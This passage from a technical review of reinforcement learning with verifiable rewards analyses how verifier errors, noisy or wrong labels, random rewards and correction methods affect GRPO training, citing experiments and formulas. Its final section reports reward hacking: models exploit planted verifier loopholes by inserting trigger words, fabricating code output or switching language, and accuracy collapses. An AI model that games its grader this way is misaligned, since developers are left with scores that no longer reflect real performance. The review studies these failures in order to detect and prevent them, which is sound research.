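The identity doesn't hold exactly in real training, for two reasons. Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so reversing an advantage doesn't exactly reverse the update. Plesner and colleagues also gave answers without a code block a fixed penalty of −0.25, which the reversals didn't affect. At p = 0.5 the identity predicts no learning, but the model's peak reward averaged 0.599 over four runs, up from 0.487 before training. The penalty could explain this, because the model still learned from it to produce a code block.

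### Whether noise changes where training ends

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask what these updates add up to over a whole run. For a single prompt, they sort the generator's possible answers into modes, or recurring ways of solving the problem, some right and some wrong. GRPO makes modes that score above average more probable and the rest less so, much as natural selection favours fitter types. If w is the total probability of the wrong modes, then in the simplest version of the model, with one right mode and one wrong one, it changes at the rate

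$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and t counts updates. Every other factor on the right is positive while w lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, their share stays where it was, apart from chance drift. If J is negative, they take over.

The size of J affects only the speed, hence the paper's slogan, "rate, not fate". (The paper prints the ratio of noisy to error-free speed as proportional to 1/J, which is upside down. Its worked example, in which a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps, has it the right way round.)

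The model also predicts that variety would fall even without noise. When several modes are correct, the one that was most probable at the start eventually replaces the others.

The claim about the end point rests on several assumptions:

- Errors depend only on whether an answer is right.
- Updates are small, and groups are large enough for luck in sampling to average out.
- The generator already produces some right answers to the prompt, because the model can't create a mode that starts with zero probability.
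- Training uses no KL penalty.

With a KL penalty, the pull towards the reference model eventually balances the push from the reward, and some wrong answers remain. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty, noise lowers the final accuracy. The size of the effect depends on β, the penalty's weight. For a prompt that the reference model solves 25% of the time, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, their formula gives a final accuracy of 57% when β is 1, against 81% without errors. When β is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, both figures are practically 100%, so in this idealised model a typical penalty makes almost no difference to the final accuracy.

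Even when verifier errors leave the end point of training unchanged in theory, they can slow learning so much that a run with a fixed budget never reaches it. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers eventually falls with the inverse square of the number of updates if the verifier is perfect, but only in inverse proportion to the number of updates if it makes any false negatives. With the same 10% and 20% error rates, reaching 1% wrong answers takes about 2.9 times as many updates as with a perfect verifier, and reaching 0.01% takes about 29 times as many.

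Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They flipped the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates and trained the model five times per setting, each time for 1,410 updates without a KL penalty.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
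| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The two rows with a J of 0.3 also fit the rule that false positives do more harm on hard prompts. For groups of eight and a success rate of 12.8%, the expected update is about 33% of the error-free update with false negatives and 27% with false positives. The measured gains were 40% and 23% of the error-free gain, respectively.

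The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than such a small negative value should cause. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model's answers grew too long and were cut off, so they scored zero and pushed J lower. They also say that 1,410 updates are too few to show where training would end, so the experiment supports the claim about speed but doesn't settle the one about the end point.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether extra computation can make up for a noisy verifier. It describes training two small models with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with increasing numbers of answers per prompt. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean training persisted, and returns to computation diminished sharply.

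This suggests that larger groups don't make up for a poor verifier's losses, but it is weaker evidence against Rad and colleagues' equation. Larger groups reduce the scatter of each update without lengthening its average step, so the equation also predicts a lasting gap if the number of updates stayed the same.

False negatives did more damage than false positives in these runs, the reverse of Rad and colleagues' result. Problem difficulty could explain the difference. If the models already solved most of the GSM8K problems, most of their answers were correct, and those are the answers that false negatives affect.

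### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, a developer can rescale each observed reward so that its average equals the true reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_+}{J}$$

If 10% of wrong answers pass and 20% of right answers fail, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for a pass and −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14, for a fail. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one.

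Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this type of fix a backward correction. El Mansouri and colleagues take the formula from earlier work on mislabelled training data and apply it to Dr. GRPO, where it restores the error-free gradient on average. The correction also multiplies the scatter by 1/J, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

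El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction with reward models whose errors they had estimated beforehand. On GSM8K, it improved all four combinations of generator and reward model, by 2.3 to 6.7 points. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gained the most, rising from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, one model improved from 9.0% to 10.5%, and another by only 0.1 points.

These gains may come less from removing noise than the method's name suggests. Subtracting f₊ has no effect once the group's average is subtracted, so with one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction only divides every Dr. GRPO advantage by J. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/J and multiplying the KL penalty's weight by J. A fair comparison would therefore tune those two settings in the uncorrected run.

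One of the synthetic tests also supports this. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% when trained on perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as a form of regularisation, but the same gap could appear if poor training settings had held back the run with perfect rewards.

Gupta and Joshi note that these runs used no clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues report that their correction still helped when clipping was on.

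When noise is heavy, the correction recovers only part of the loss. With error rates of 30% and 40%, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.9% on a set of competition problems without the correction and 31.6% with it, compared with 52.2% with error-free rewards. The corrected gradient is the same on average as the error-free one, but each update is much noisier.

**GRPO cancels the backward correction.** Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the group's average by the same constant, and dividing every reward by J also divides the standard deviation by J, so GRPO's normalization removes both changes. In the group with one accepted answer, the corrected rewards are 1.29 and −0.14, but the accepted answer's advantage is still +2.65.

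El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the divisor. They estimate how much the true rewards vary within the group by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that verifier errors would be expected to add:

$$Z = \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\, f_-(1-f_-) + (1-\bar r)\, f_+(1-f_+)}{J^2}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average corrected reward, and the variance has the group size minus one as its divisor. The method then divides by √Z instead of the usual standard deviation.

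Z can be very unreliable in small groups. For the group with one accepted answer and error rates of 10% and 20%, subtracting 0.189 from the variance of 0.255 leaves a Z of 0.066. The accepted answer's advantage rises from +2.65 to about +4.85, although with perfect rewards it would have been +1.73. If the two error rates are swapped, Z is −0.087, and because a variance can't be negative, the method substitutes a small positive constant. The choice of constant matters because the advantages are divided by its square root, so a tiny value would make them enormous.

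With this adjustment, GRPO improved by 2.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K with two reward models. The same experiment also tested GRPO with only the backward correction, which by El Mansouri and colleagues' own algebra should behave exactly like ordinary GRPO. It scored 3.7 points lower than ordinary GRPO with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. They read the drop as confirmation that both parts of their method are necessary, but differences between runs are a more likely cause and could also account for the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points. The evidence from a test with artificial noise is somewhat better, because the two equivalent versions finished within 0.3 points of each other and the full method gained 2.2.

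**The forward correction** of Cai and colleagues leaves the rewards alone and changes the weight each output gets in the update. It needs only the false negative rate. One set of weights with the required property is +f₋ for an accepted output and −(1 − f₋) for a rejected one. The average weight of a right output is then

$$(1-f_-)\,f_- - f_-\,(1-f_-) = 0$$

and that of a wrong output is

$$f_+\,f_- - (1-f_+)(1-f_-) = -J$$

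Each output's weight is its observed reward minus the constant 1 − f₋. On average, training with these weights leaves right outputs alone and pushes wrong ones down. Because probabilities must add up to one, right outputs gain the probability that wrong ones lose, and the expected update is J times the error-free one. Using a different constant would change the variance of the update but not its average. The weights have to replace GRPO's subtraction of the group average, which would cancel the constant if applied afterwards.

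Cai and colleagues report that both of their corrections beat uncorrected training on mathematics, and that the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi report one of the results as 31.2 with correction and 20.4 without.

### What the corrections need to know

The backward and variance-adjusted corrections need both error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that J's relative error stays below δ with probability 1 − α if the developer checks at least

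$$m = \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\alpha}$$

right outputs and as many wrong ones. For a J of 0.7, an error of at most 10% and 95% confidence, that means about 1,800 of each. The bound is very cautious. They used 747 of each, for which it guarantees errors of no more than 18% and 24% for their two mathematics reward models. The usual standard-error calculation gives about 6% and 10%.

Dr. GRPO hardly needs such precision, because a mistake in J changes the length of the update but not its direction, unless the estimate has the wrong sign. An audit of 100 outputs is accurate enough. The variance-adjusted version needs more accurate estimates, because Z is the difference between two quantities of similar size, and small mistakes in the error rates can change it a lot.

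Which outputs you check probably matters more than how many. El Mansouri and colleagues created wrong outputs by altering numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs. A generator's own mistakes may be easier or harder for a reward model to detect, so the measured false positive rate may not apply in training.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejected. The share it overturns gives the estimate. Gupta and Joshi put the extra work at about 10% of rejections. The method suits rule-based checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but the estimate depends on how accurate the small model is.

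Each of these experiments used the same pair of error rates for every prompt. Corrections of this kind can fail when errors depend on the question. For example, Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when the wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes.

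## How much noise training can bear: the experiments

Experiments on reward noise have produced very different results. Some models learned almost as much with 40% of their rewards reversed as with correct ones, and one improved greatly on rewards assigned at random. Others lost about ten points of accuracy because of wrong labels. The results differ partly because "noise" covers both errors that cancel out over a run and errors that training reinforces, and partly because some models improve under almost any reward.

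### Early reports of robustness

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, on 57,000 mathematics problems. They used proximal policy optimisation with four answers per question and no KL penalty. With a chosen probability, they reversed the rewards of all four answers to a question at once, so right answers scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1.

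The model started at 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.85% with error-free rewards. With rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, it peaked at 72.02%. Training collapsed only when the share reached 50%, where J is zero.

The low starting score of 5% exaggerates the 67-point gain, which makes the loss of under 4 points look tiny by comparison. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model at 41.6% before training, using a different prompt. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning to put the final answer where the checker looks for it, which takes little signal.

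Another experiment by Lv and colleagues makes the result harder to interpret. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", regardless of its answer. Its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as its reasoning grew so long that it hit the length limit before giving an answer. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

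The phrase experiment also shows that this model's MATH-500 scores barely differ between good and bad rewards. The model reached 70.2% when trained with a reward that never checked the answer, and 75.9% with a perfect one. Training with 40% of rewards reversed brought it only about a third of the way from the lower score to the higher.

Tolerance also varied between models. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B still learned at a reversal rate of 40%, though more slowly, while Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 at a rate of 30%.

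Lv and colleagues found that training tolerated less noise when the rewards were learned. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended questions, using reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers to 200 questions. Training with the 85% reward model gave a net win rate only 4 points above training with the 75% one, a lead that could be due to chance, but 25 points above training with the 65% one. The 65% reward model's scores also varied less, so its lower accuracy may not be the only reason it failed.

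Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps on five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
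| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the coin toss or the wrong answers, and some got worse.

### Why a coin toss can raise a score

A coin toss is equally likely to reward any answer, so the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, which limits how far one batch of outputs can change a token's probability.

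If each reward is a fair coin toss, an output is as likely to get an advantage of A as of −A. In their analysis of whole-group reversals, Plesner and colleagues work out what happens to the clipped objective in this case. Averaging over the two signs leaves

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|A|\,D(\rho)$$

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and D(ρ) is the distance by which ρ lies outside the clipping limits. Inside the limits the average is zero, so the rewards cancel. Outside them, the update pulls the probability back.

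This pull affects common and rare tokens differently. With ε at 0.2, it acts on a token that started at a probability of 0.1 if that probability rises above 0.12 or falls below 0.08. A token that started at 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because no probability exceeds 1, so the pull acts only if its probability falls below 0.72. Clipping therefore helps keep likely tokens likely, so training on random rewards can strengthen the model's existing habits.

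Before training on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Of those answers, 60.9% were right, compared with 28% of the others. After the training, it wrote code in 95.6% of answers. When Shao and colleagues, instead of training the model, made it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%.

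Other models have less useful habits. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B writes code in 92.2% of its answers, but those answers are right less often than the rest (39.9% against 61.5%). Strengthening that habit should make the model less accurate, which may be why Lv and colleagues' run on it collapsed at 50% reversals.

The evidence that clipping causes the improvement from random rewards is good but incomplete. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, or avoided it by making a single update per batch, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps. However, results without clipping varied widely between runs, and some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) confirms that clipping makes a model's outputs less varied when rewards are uninformative, but finds that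 reducing variety alone isn't enough to improve accuracy.

Another possible explanation is that the test questions were in the model's pretraining data, and any training that makes the model more confident helps it recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with random rewards, reversed rewards and rewards for the model's most common wrong answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

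Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest this. On the 2024 AIME, training with random rewards and training with wrong labels each added 10.2 points, while training with correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data, the rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to a few problems.

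Two other papers disagree about how much memorisation matters. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers of the network that switch it from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, but this test would also pick out questions the model had learned to solve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that random rewards can help without contamination. Its evidence is that none of its training datasets appear among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but that list may be incomplete.

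The model learned little that was new from random rewards, whether its improvement came from memorised answers or from a habit of writing code. A developer can check for this effect by briefly training the same model once on a random reward and once on a reward that checks only the format. Only improvement beyond what these two runs achieve is evidence that the real reward is informative.

### Wrong labels after relabelling

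Zhu and Kang suspected that many of the "wrong" labels in Shao and colleagues' dataset were right. They checked 20 and found that 8 were correct. They then cleaned the whole set in four stages:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, since the original reference often gave only one.
2. The program math-verify compared each supposedly wrong label with that list.
3. GPT-5 rechecked the labels that still looked wrong, in case they differed from a correct answer only in format.
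4. The researchers inspected 100 random cases, added the errors they found to GPT-5's instructions and repeated the check on a fresh sample. The last sample contained no errors, so the true rate is probably below 3%.

This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. Mistakes by GPT-5 Pro matter little here, because a false match only discards a usable example. (If the true share of correct labels was 16.4%, finding 8 or more in a sample of 20 would happen only about 1% of the time, so the first sample was probably unlucky.)

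Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on entirely wrong labels than when trained on correct ones, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on problems from the AMC, an easier American competition. With the wrong labels, it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and on some tests it did up to 5.6 points worse.

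The wrong labels came from the model's own wrong answers, so they reinforced mistakes it already tended to make and gave it 149% more reward than correct labels did. Its outputs also became less varied. After training, the model solved more problems than before when given one attempt at each, but its score with several attempts fell by up to 6.1 points. Training on correct labels raised the score with several attempts.

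This weakens Shao and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't overturn all of it. As they reported, training on labels that are all wrong can improve a model's single-attempt score, though such labels are far less useful than correct ones.

Models trained on wrong labels trailed those trained on correct ones by 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and by 9 in Zhu and Kang's. Relabelling may not explain the whole increase, because Zhu and Kang's settings also make only one update per batch, which means clipping has no effect. If clipping helped the model trained on wrong labels in the earlier experiment, removing it would also widen the gap. Training on the original labels with Zhu and Kang's settings would separate the two causes.

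Random labels did more damage than the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score, even though they stopped training after two passes over the data to limit the collapse.

This doesn't contradict the gains from coin tosses, because a coin toss rewards half the outputs, whatever they contain, while a random label rewards only an answer that happens to match it. If one of 16 answers matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26. The model can raise its reward only by guessing numbers unrelated to the question. The learning rate, five times that of Lv and colleagues, may have made the damage worse.

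Mixing correct and wrong labels did less harm. The average drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The trend is convincing, but the drop at 10% could be chance. A single score of 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the competition tests are smaller.

### Testing the proposed remedies

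Zhu and Kang tested five modified algorithms with half the labels wrong:

- Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards.
- PGFC is the forward correction described earlier, here given the true noise rate.
- DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal and loosens the upper clipping limit.
- TIS adds to DAPO a correction for small differences between the software that samples outputs and the software that trains on them.
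- SAPO replaces the sharp clipping limits with gradual ones.

None of them beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks. All finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels.

The experiment is a fair test of the forward correction, which failed even with information that a developer would normally have to estimate. It is a much weaker test of clipping, because with one update per batch there is almost nothing to clip. SAPO should therefore behave much like ordinary GRPO, and the changed clipping limits in DAPO and TIS should make little difference.

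Zhu and Kang also tested human errors, using the BIRD collection of database questions. One researcher reviewed each of 600 examples and fixed any errors, then another checked the result. They repeated this until they agreed, changing 372 examples in total.

They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected examples. They used a test set that had also been corrected, so that errors in it wouldn't affect the comparison. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples. With the forward correction, models trained on the original examples still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected ones, and one did much worse than with ordinary GRPO.

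Correcting the labels took little work compared with the training that used them. Each run made ten passes over the examples, with 16 answers per example on each pass, for a total of 96,000 reward queries. Correcting a faulty label once therefore fixed the standard used to score 160 answers.

### Errors redrawn at every visit

The whole-group reversals of Plesner and colleagues, described earlier, change between visits to the same problem. The main runs trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems from the MBPP collection. The table gives the average unit-test reward, as a percentage, on 90 other problems late in training. This average was 48.7% before training.

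| Groups reversed | Runs | Reward late in training | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 89.0% | – | – |
| 5% | 3 | 88.2% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 88.4% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 88.4% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 87.0% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 80.6% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

At 50%, the average fell to 35.5%, with enormous differences between runs.

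Losses from noise of up to 20% were therefore small on average, but the intervals include losses of about 3 or 4 points. The intervals also cover only differences between training runs, so a different set of 90 problems could give different results.

Repetition helps explain why training withstood so much noise. With 48 problems per step, each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps. If 20% of the groups are reversed, hardly any problem is reversed most of the times it comes up. That share rises to just under 1% of problems at 30% and about 12% at 40%. This simple calculation ignores the order of training, but it fits the sharp drop between 30% and 40%.

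Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of introducing errors at the same 10% rate. They reversed all results for a group, one test's results for the whole group, all results for one output, or single test results. The table shows rewards at the end of training for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B.

| What was reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| The whole group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
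| One test across the group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All tests for one output | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Single test results | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Errors made separately for each output did more harm than errors shared by the group. This contradicts Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for whole questions because they thought separate reversals would hardly affect the final result. Most rows rest on one or two runs, so the exact losses are uncertain, but separate errors did more harm in both models. This also fits the earlier calculation, in which separate errors gave some wrong answers large undeserved advantages.

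Model judges produced a much wider range of results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge predicting whether each test would pass, Qwen3 8B finished at 86.9%, 1.5 points below its score when trained on real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% early in training and fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results in the outputs they scored, so their false negative rates don't explain the difference. The smaller judge's passes were less reliable, but each judge had only one run and scored a different model's outputs, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. It still shows that a judge's errors can do far more damage than random reversals.

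Some ordinary sampling settings affected results more than moderate noise did. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes outputs less varied, cut Qwen3 8B's best reward from 90.0% to 80.3% in a run with no reward errors. Restricting sampling to the most likely tokens (a top-p of 0.95) cut it to 82.9%. Both losses are larger than the 2-point loss from reversing 30% of groups, so a developer with disappointing results should check these settings before blaming the reward.

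In a smaller test on graduate-level science questions, 30% reversals did not lower the model's best score, which was 60.0% without reversals and 60.3% with them. But training had added only 6 points, and each setting was run once, so the test could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

### Why the results disagree

A single noise percentage hides what happens on each prompt. If 20% of rewards are reversed at random, every prompt has a J of 0.6. If 20% of prompts have wrong labels, the other 80% have a J of 1. On a prompt with a wrong label, every right answer fails, so the false negative rate is 1 and

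$$J = 1 - f_+ - 1 = -f_+$$

where f₊ is the share of wrong answers that match the label.

The effect of a wrong label depends on whether the model can produce it as an answer. If it can, J is negative, and the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that training will make that wrong answer more common. If it never does, J is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt because all its answers get the same reward. Labels taken from a model's own mistakes are especially harmful because the model already tends to produce them.

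This also makes the published percentages hard to compare. If half the labels are wrong, the average J over all prompts is (1 − f₊)/2. For f₊ between 0 and 0.5, reversing 25% to 38% of rewards gives the same average. Zhu and Kang's losses of 3.1 to 7.3 points at "50% noise" then look similar to the losses from reversals. Plesner and colleagues reported losses of 2.0 points at 30% reversal and 8.4 at 40%, and Lv and colleagues reported 3.8 at 40%. The tasks differ, so the match is rough, but the experiments disagree less than their titles suggest.

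Training on the same problem repeatedly widens the difference between random reversals and wrong labels. A problem whose rewards are reversed on one pass will usually get correct rewards on the next, but a wrong label causes the same error on every pass, so the model can learn the false answer. Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs used each label to grade 48 answers over three passes.

Lv and colleagues' result needs a different explanation. Their main results cover only 150 steps of 128 questions each, about a third of the dataset, so the model had little or no chance to see a question again with correct rewards. The reward errors probably cancelled out across questions. Reversing the rewards for a question rewards every wrong answer to it, but wrong answers to different questions have little in common for the model to learn.

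**Longer training** can help when errors are random and hurt when labels are wrong. Some of Plesner and colleagues' runs were still improving after step 259, as expected if random errors mainly slow learning down. Zhu and Kang's run on entirely wrong labels peaked at around step 200 and then declined. With half the labels wrong, scores on AIME problems showed signs of collapse after step 400. A short experiment can therefore overstate the harm from random errors and understate the harm from wrong labels.

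**Larger groups** don't compensate for wrong labels either. Sampling more answers per prompt averages out errors that are independent across answers, but a wrong label affects the grading of every answer to that prompt. In the GSM8K experiments described earlier, larger groups didn't close the gap with clean training.

**The base model** affects both the size of the gain and the tolerance for errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% reversals in Lv and colleagues' mathematics experiment. In Plesner and colleagues' Python experiment, the same model reached a best score of 64.3% with 20% reversals, close to its best of 65.8% without errors. Its scores later fell sharply both with and without errors. Tolerance measured on one model and task therefore does not reliably predict tolerance on another.

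The table below pairs each possible audit finding with the relevant results. Most of the results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and losses are in points relative to training on a correct reward.

| What the audit finds | Loss in the closest experiment | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors shared by a whole group, up to 20% | Under 1, but possibly as much as 4 (Plesner and colleagues) | Train as usual |
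| The same errors at 30% | 2, possibly 4 (Plesner and colleagues) | Train if that loss is acceptable |
| The same errors at 40% | 4 in mathematics (Lv and colleagues), 8 in Python (Plesner and colleagues) | Improve the reward first |
| Random errors on separate outputs or tests, 10% | 2 to 5 (Plesner and colleagues) | Train, but allow for a larger loss than with shared errors |
| Wrong reference answers, 10% | 1.5 (Zhu and Kang) | Correct them if checking is affordable |
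| Wrong reference answers, 50% or more | 3 to 7 at 50%, 8 to 10 at 100% (Zhu and Kang) | Correct or remove them before training |
| Faulty human labels, 62% | 6 to 12 (Zhu and Kang) | Correct a small set by hand and train on that |
| A model judge whose errors depend on the output | 1.5 with a large judge, 23 with a small one (Plesner and colleagues) | Repeat the audit during training and stop if true scores fall |

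## Rewards that are wrong in a consistent direction

Random errors stay equally common throughout training because the generator can't affect them, whereas systematic errors depend on the output, so training can make them more or less common. For example, if a verifier passes every answer that contains a certain word, its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers containing that word. Those answers are rewarded, so the word becomes more common and the false positive rate rises.

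### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues studied this by deliberately adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to solve sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. They measured the models' true accuracy and the verifier's error rates at every step. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 other problems, averaged over 16 attempts.

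| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passed half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Failed half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Failed right answers that set equations on their own line | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Failed right answers that did not | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passed answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
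| Passed any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passed any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper distinguishes three bad outcomes: delay, where accuracy lags behind a run with error-free rewards but ends near it; plateau, where accuracy rises and then levels off well below that run; and collapse, where accuracy falls. Random errors and consistent false negatives caused delay, while consistent false positives caused plateaus or collapse. The pattern held over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

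"Delay" understates the problem in some of these runs. After 500 steps, OLMo was still 9 to 14 points behind in two of the false-negative rows, and a learning rate that shrinks over the run leaves little chance to catch up. The plateaus are also worse than they look, because sampling from the untrained Qwen model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1 gives 53.3%. Training for 500 steps on the "Certainly" verifier scored only 11 points higher than that.

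### Why false positives do more harm

A verifier that makes only false negatives never rewards a wrong answer. The generator can raise its score only by giving correct answers in a form the verifier accepts, so it first stops using the rejected form and then learns the task as usual. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues marked as wrong every answer that a language detector classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, which a developer might not want, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

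The generator can't avoid a reward error by changing its answers if the error depends on the question rather than the answer. For example, if a verifier fails every answer in one subject, all the rewards in that subject are equal, so the model learns nothing about it.

False positives reward a feature of the answer other than correctness. The models initially solved about 20% of problems, so answers without the trigger word passed at about that rate, while answers with it always passed. Adding the word was therefore the quickest way to raise the score. Once every answer contains the word, all rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so accuracy stays at whatever level the new style of answer produces.

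This explains why two trigger words had such different effects. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

The collapse also shows a limit of Youden's J. These verifiers never rejected a correct answer, so J was one minus the false positive rate and couldn't fall below zero. Under Rad and colleagues' rule, the share of wrong answers should therefore not have grown, but it grew until almost all answers were wrong. The rule failed here because it assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct.

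A less reliable loophole did less damage. When wrong answers containing "python" passed 80% of the time, training was very slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% training was close to normal. Right answers always passed, so solving the problem eventually earned more reward than writing the word. Some loopholes are also hard to learn. When the verifier passed wrong answers of a certain length, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed.

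### Predicting the outcome from the trigger

To predict whether a trigger leads to a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues use its conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it:

$$C = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_m}{m}$$

Here m is the number of sampled outputs with the trigger, and each A* is the advantage that the trusted reward would give one of them. Suppose one of four answers is right, so it has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, C is about +0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, C is −0.58.

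They trained OLMo once for each of 51 three-word triggers that appeared in 5% to 15% of its outputs before training. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

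Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with right answers, and training then plateaued. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt. "Let me verify" had about the same negative conditional advantage but was half as common, and it disappeared before it could cause harm.

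A developer who suspects a particular flaw can compute both numbers before training from a sample of the model's outputs with trusted labels. Both numbers vary between models. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that loophole had no effect on it. A rare flaw can still be unsafe. "Rare" here means one output in twenty, and Huang and colleagues' generator learned to answer with a single bracket, which hardly any model does at first.

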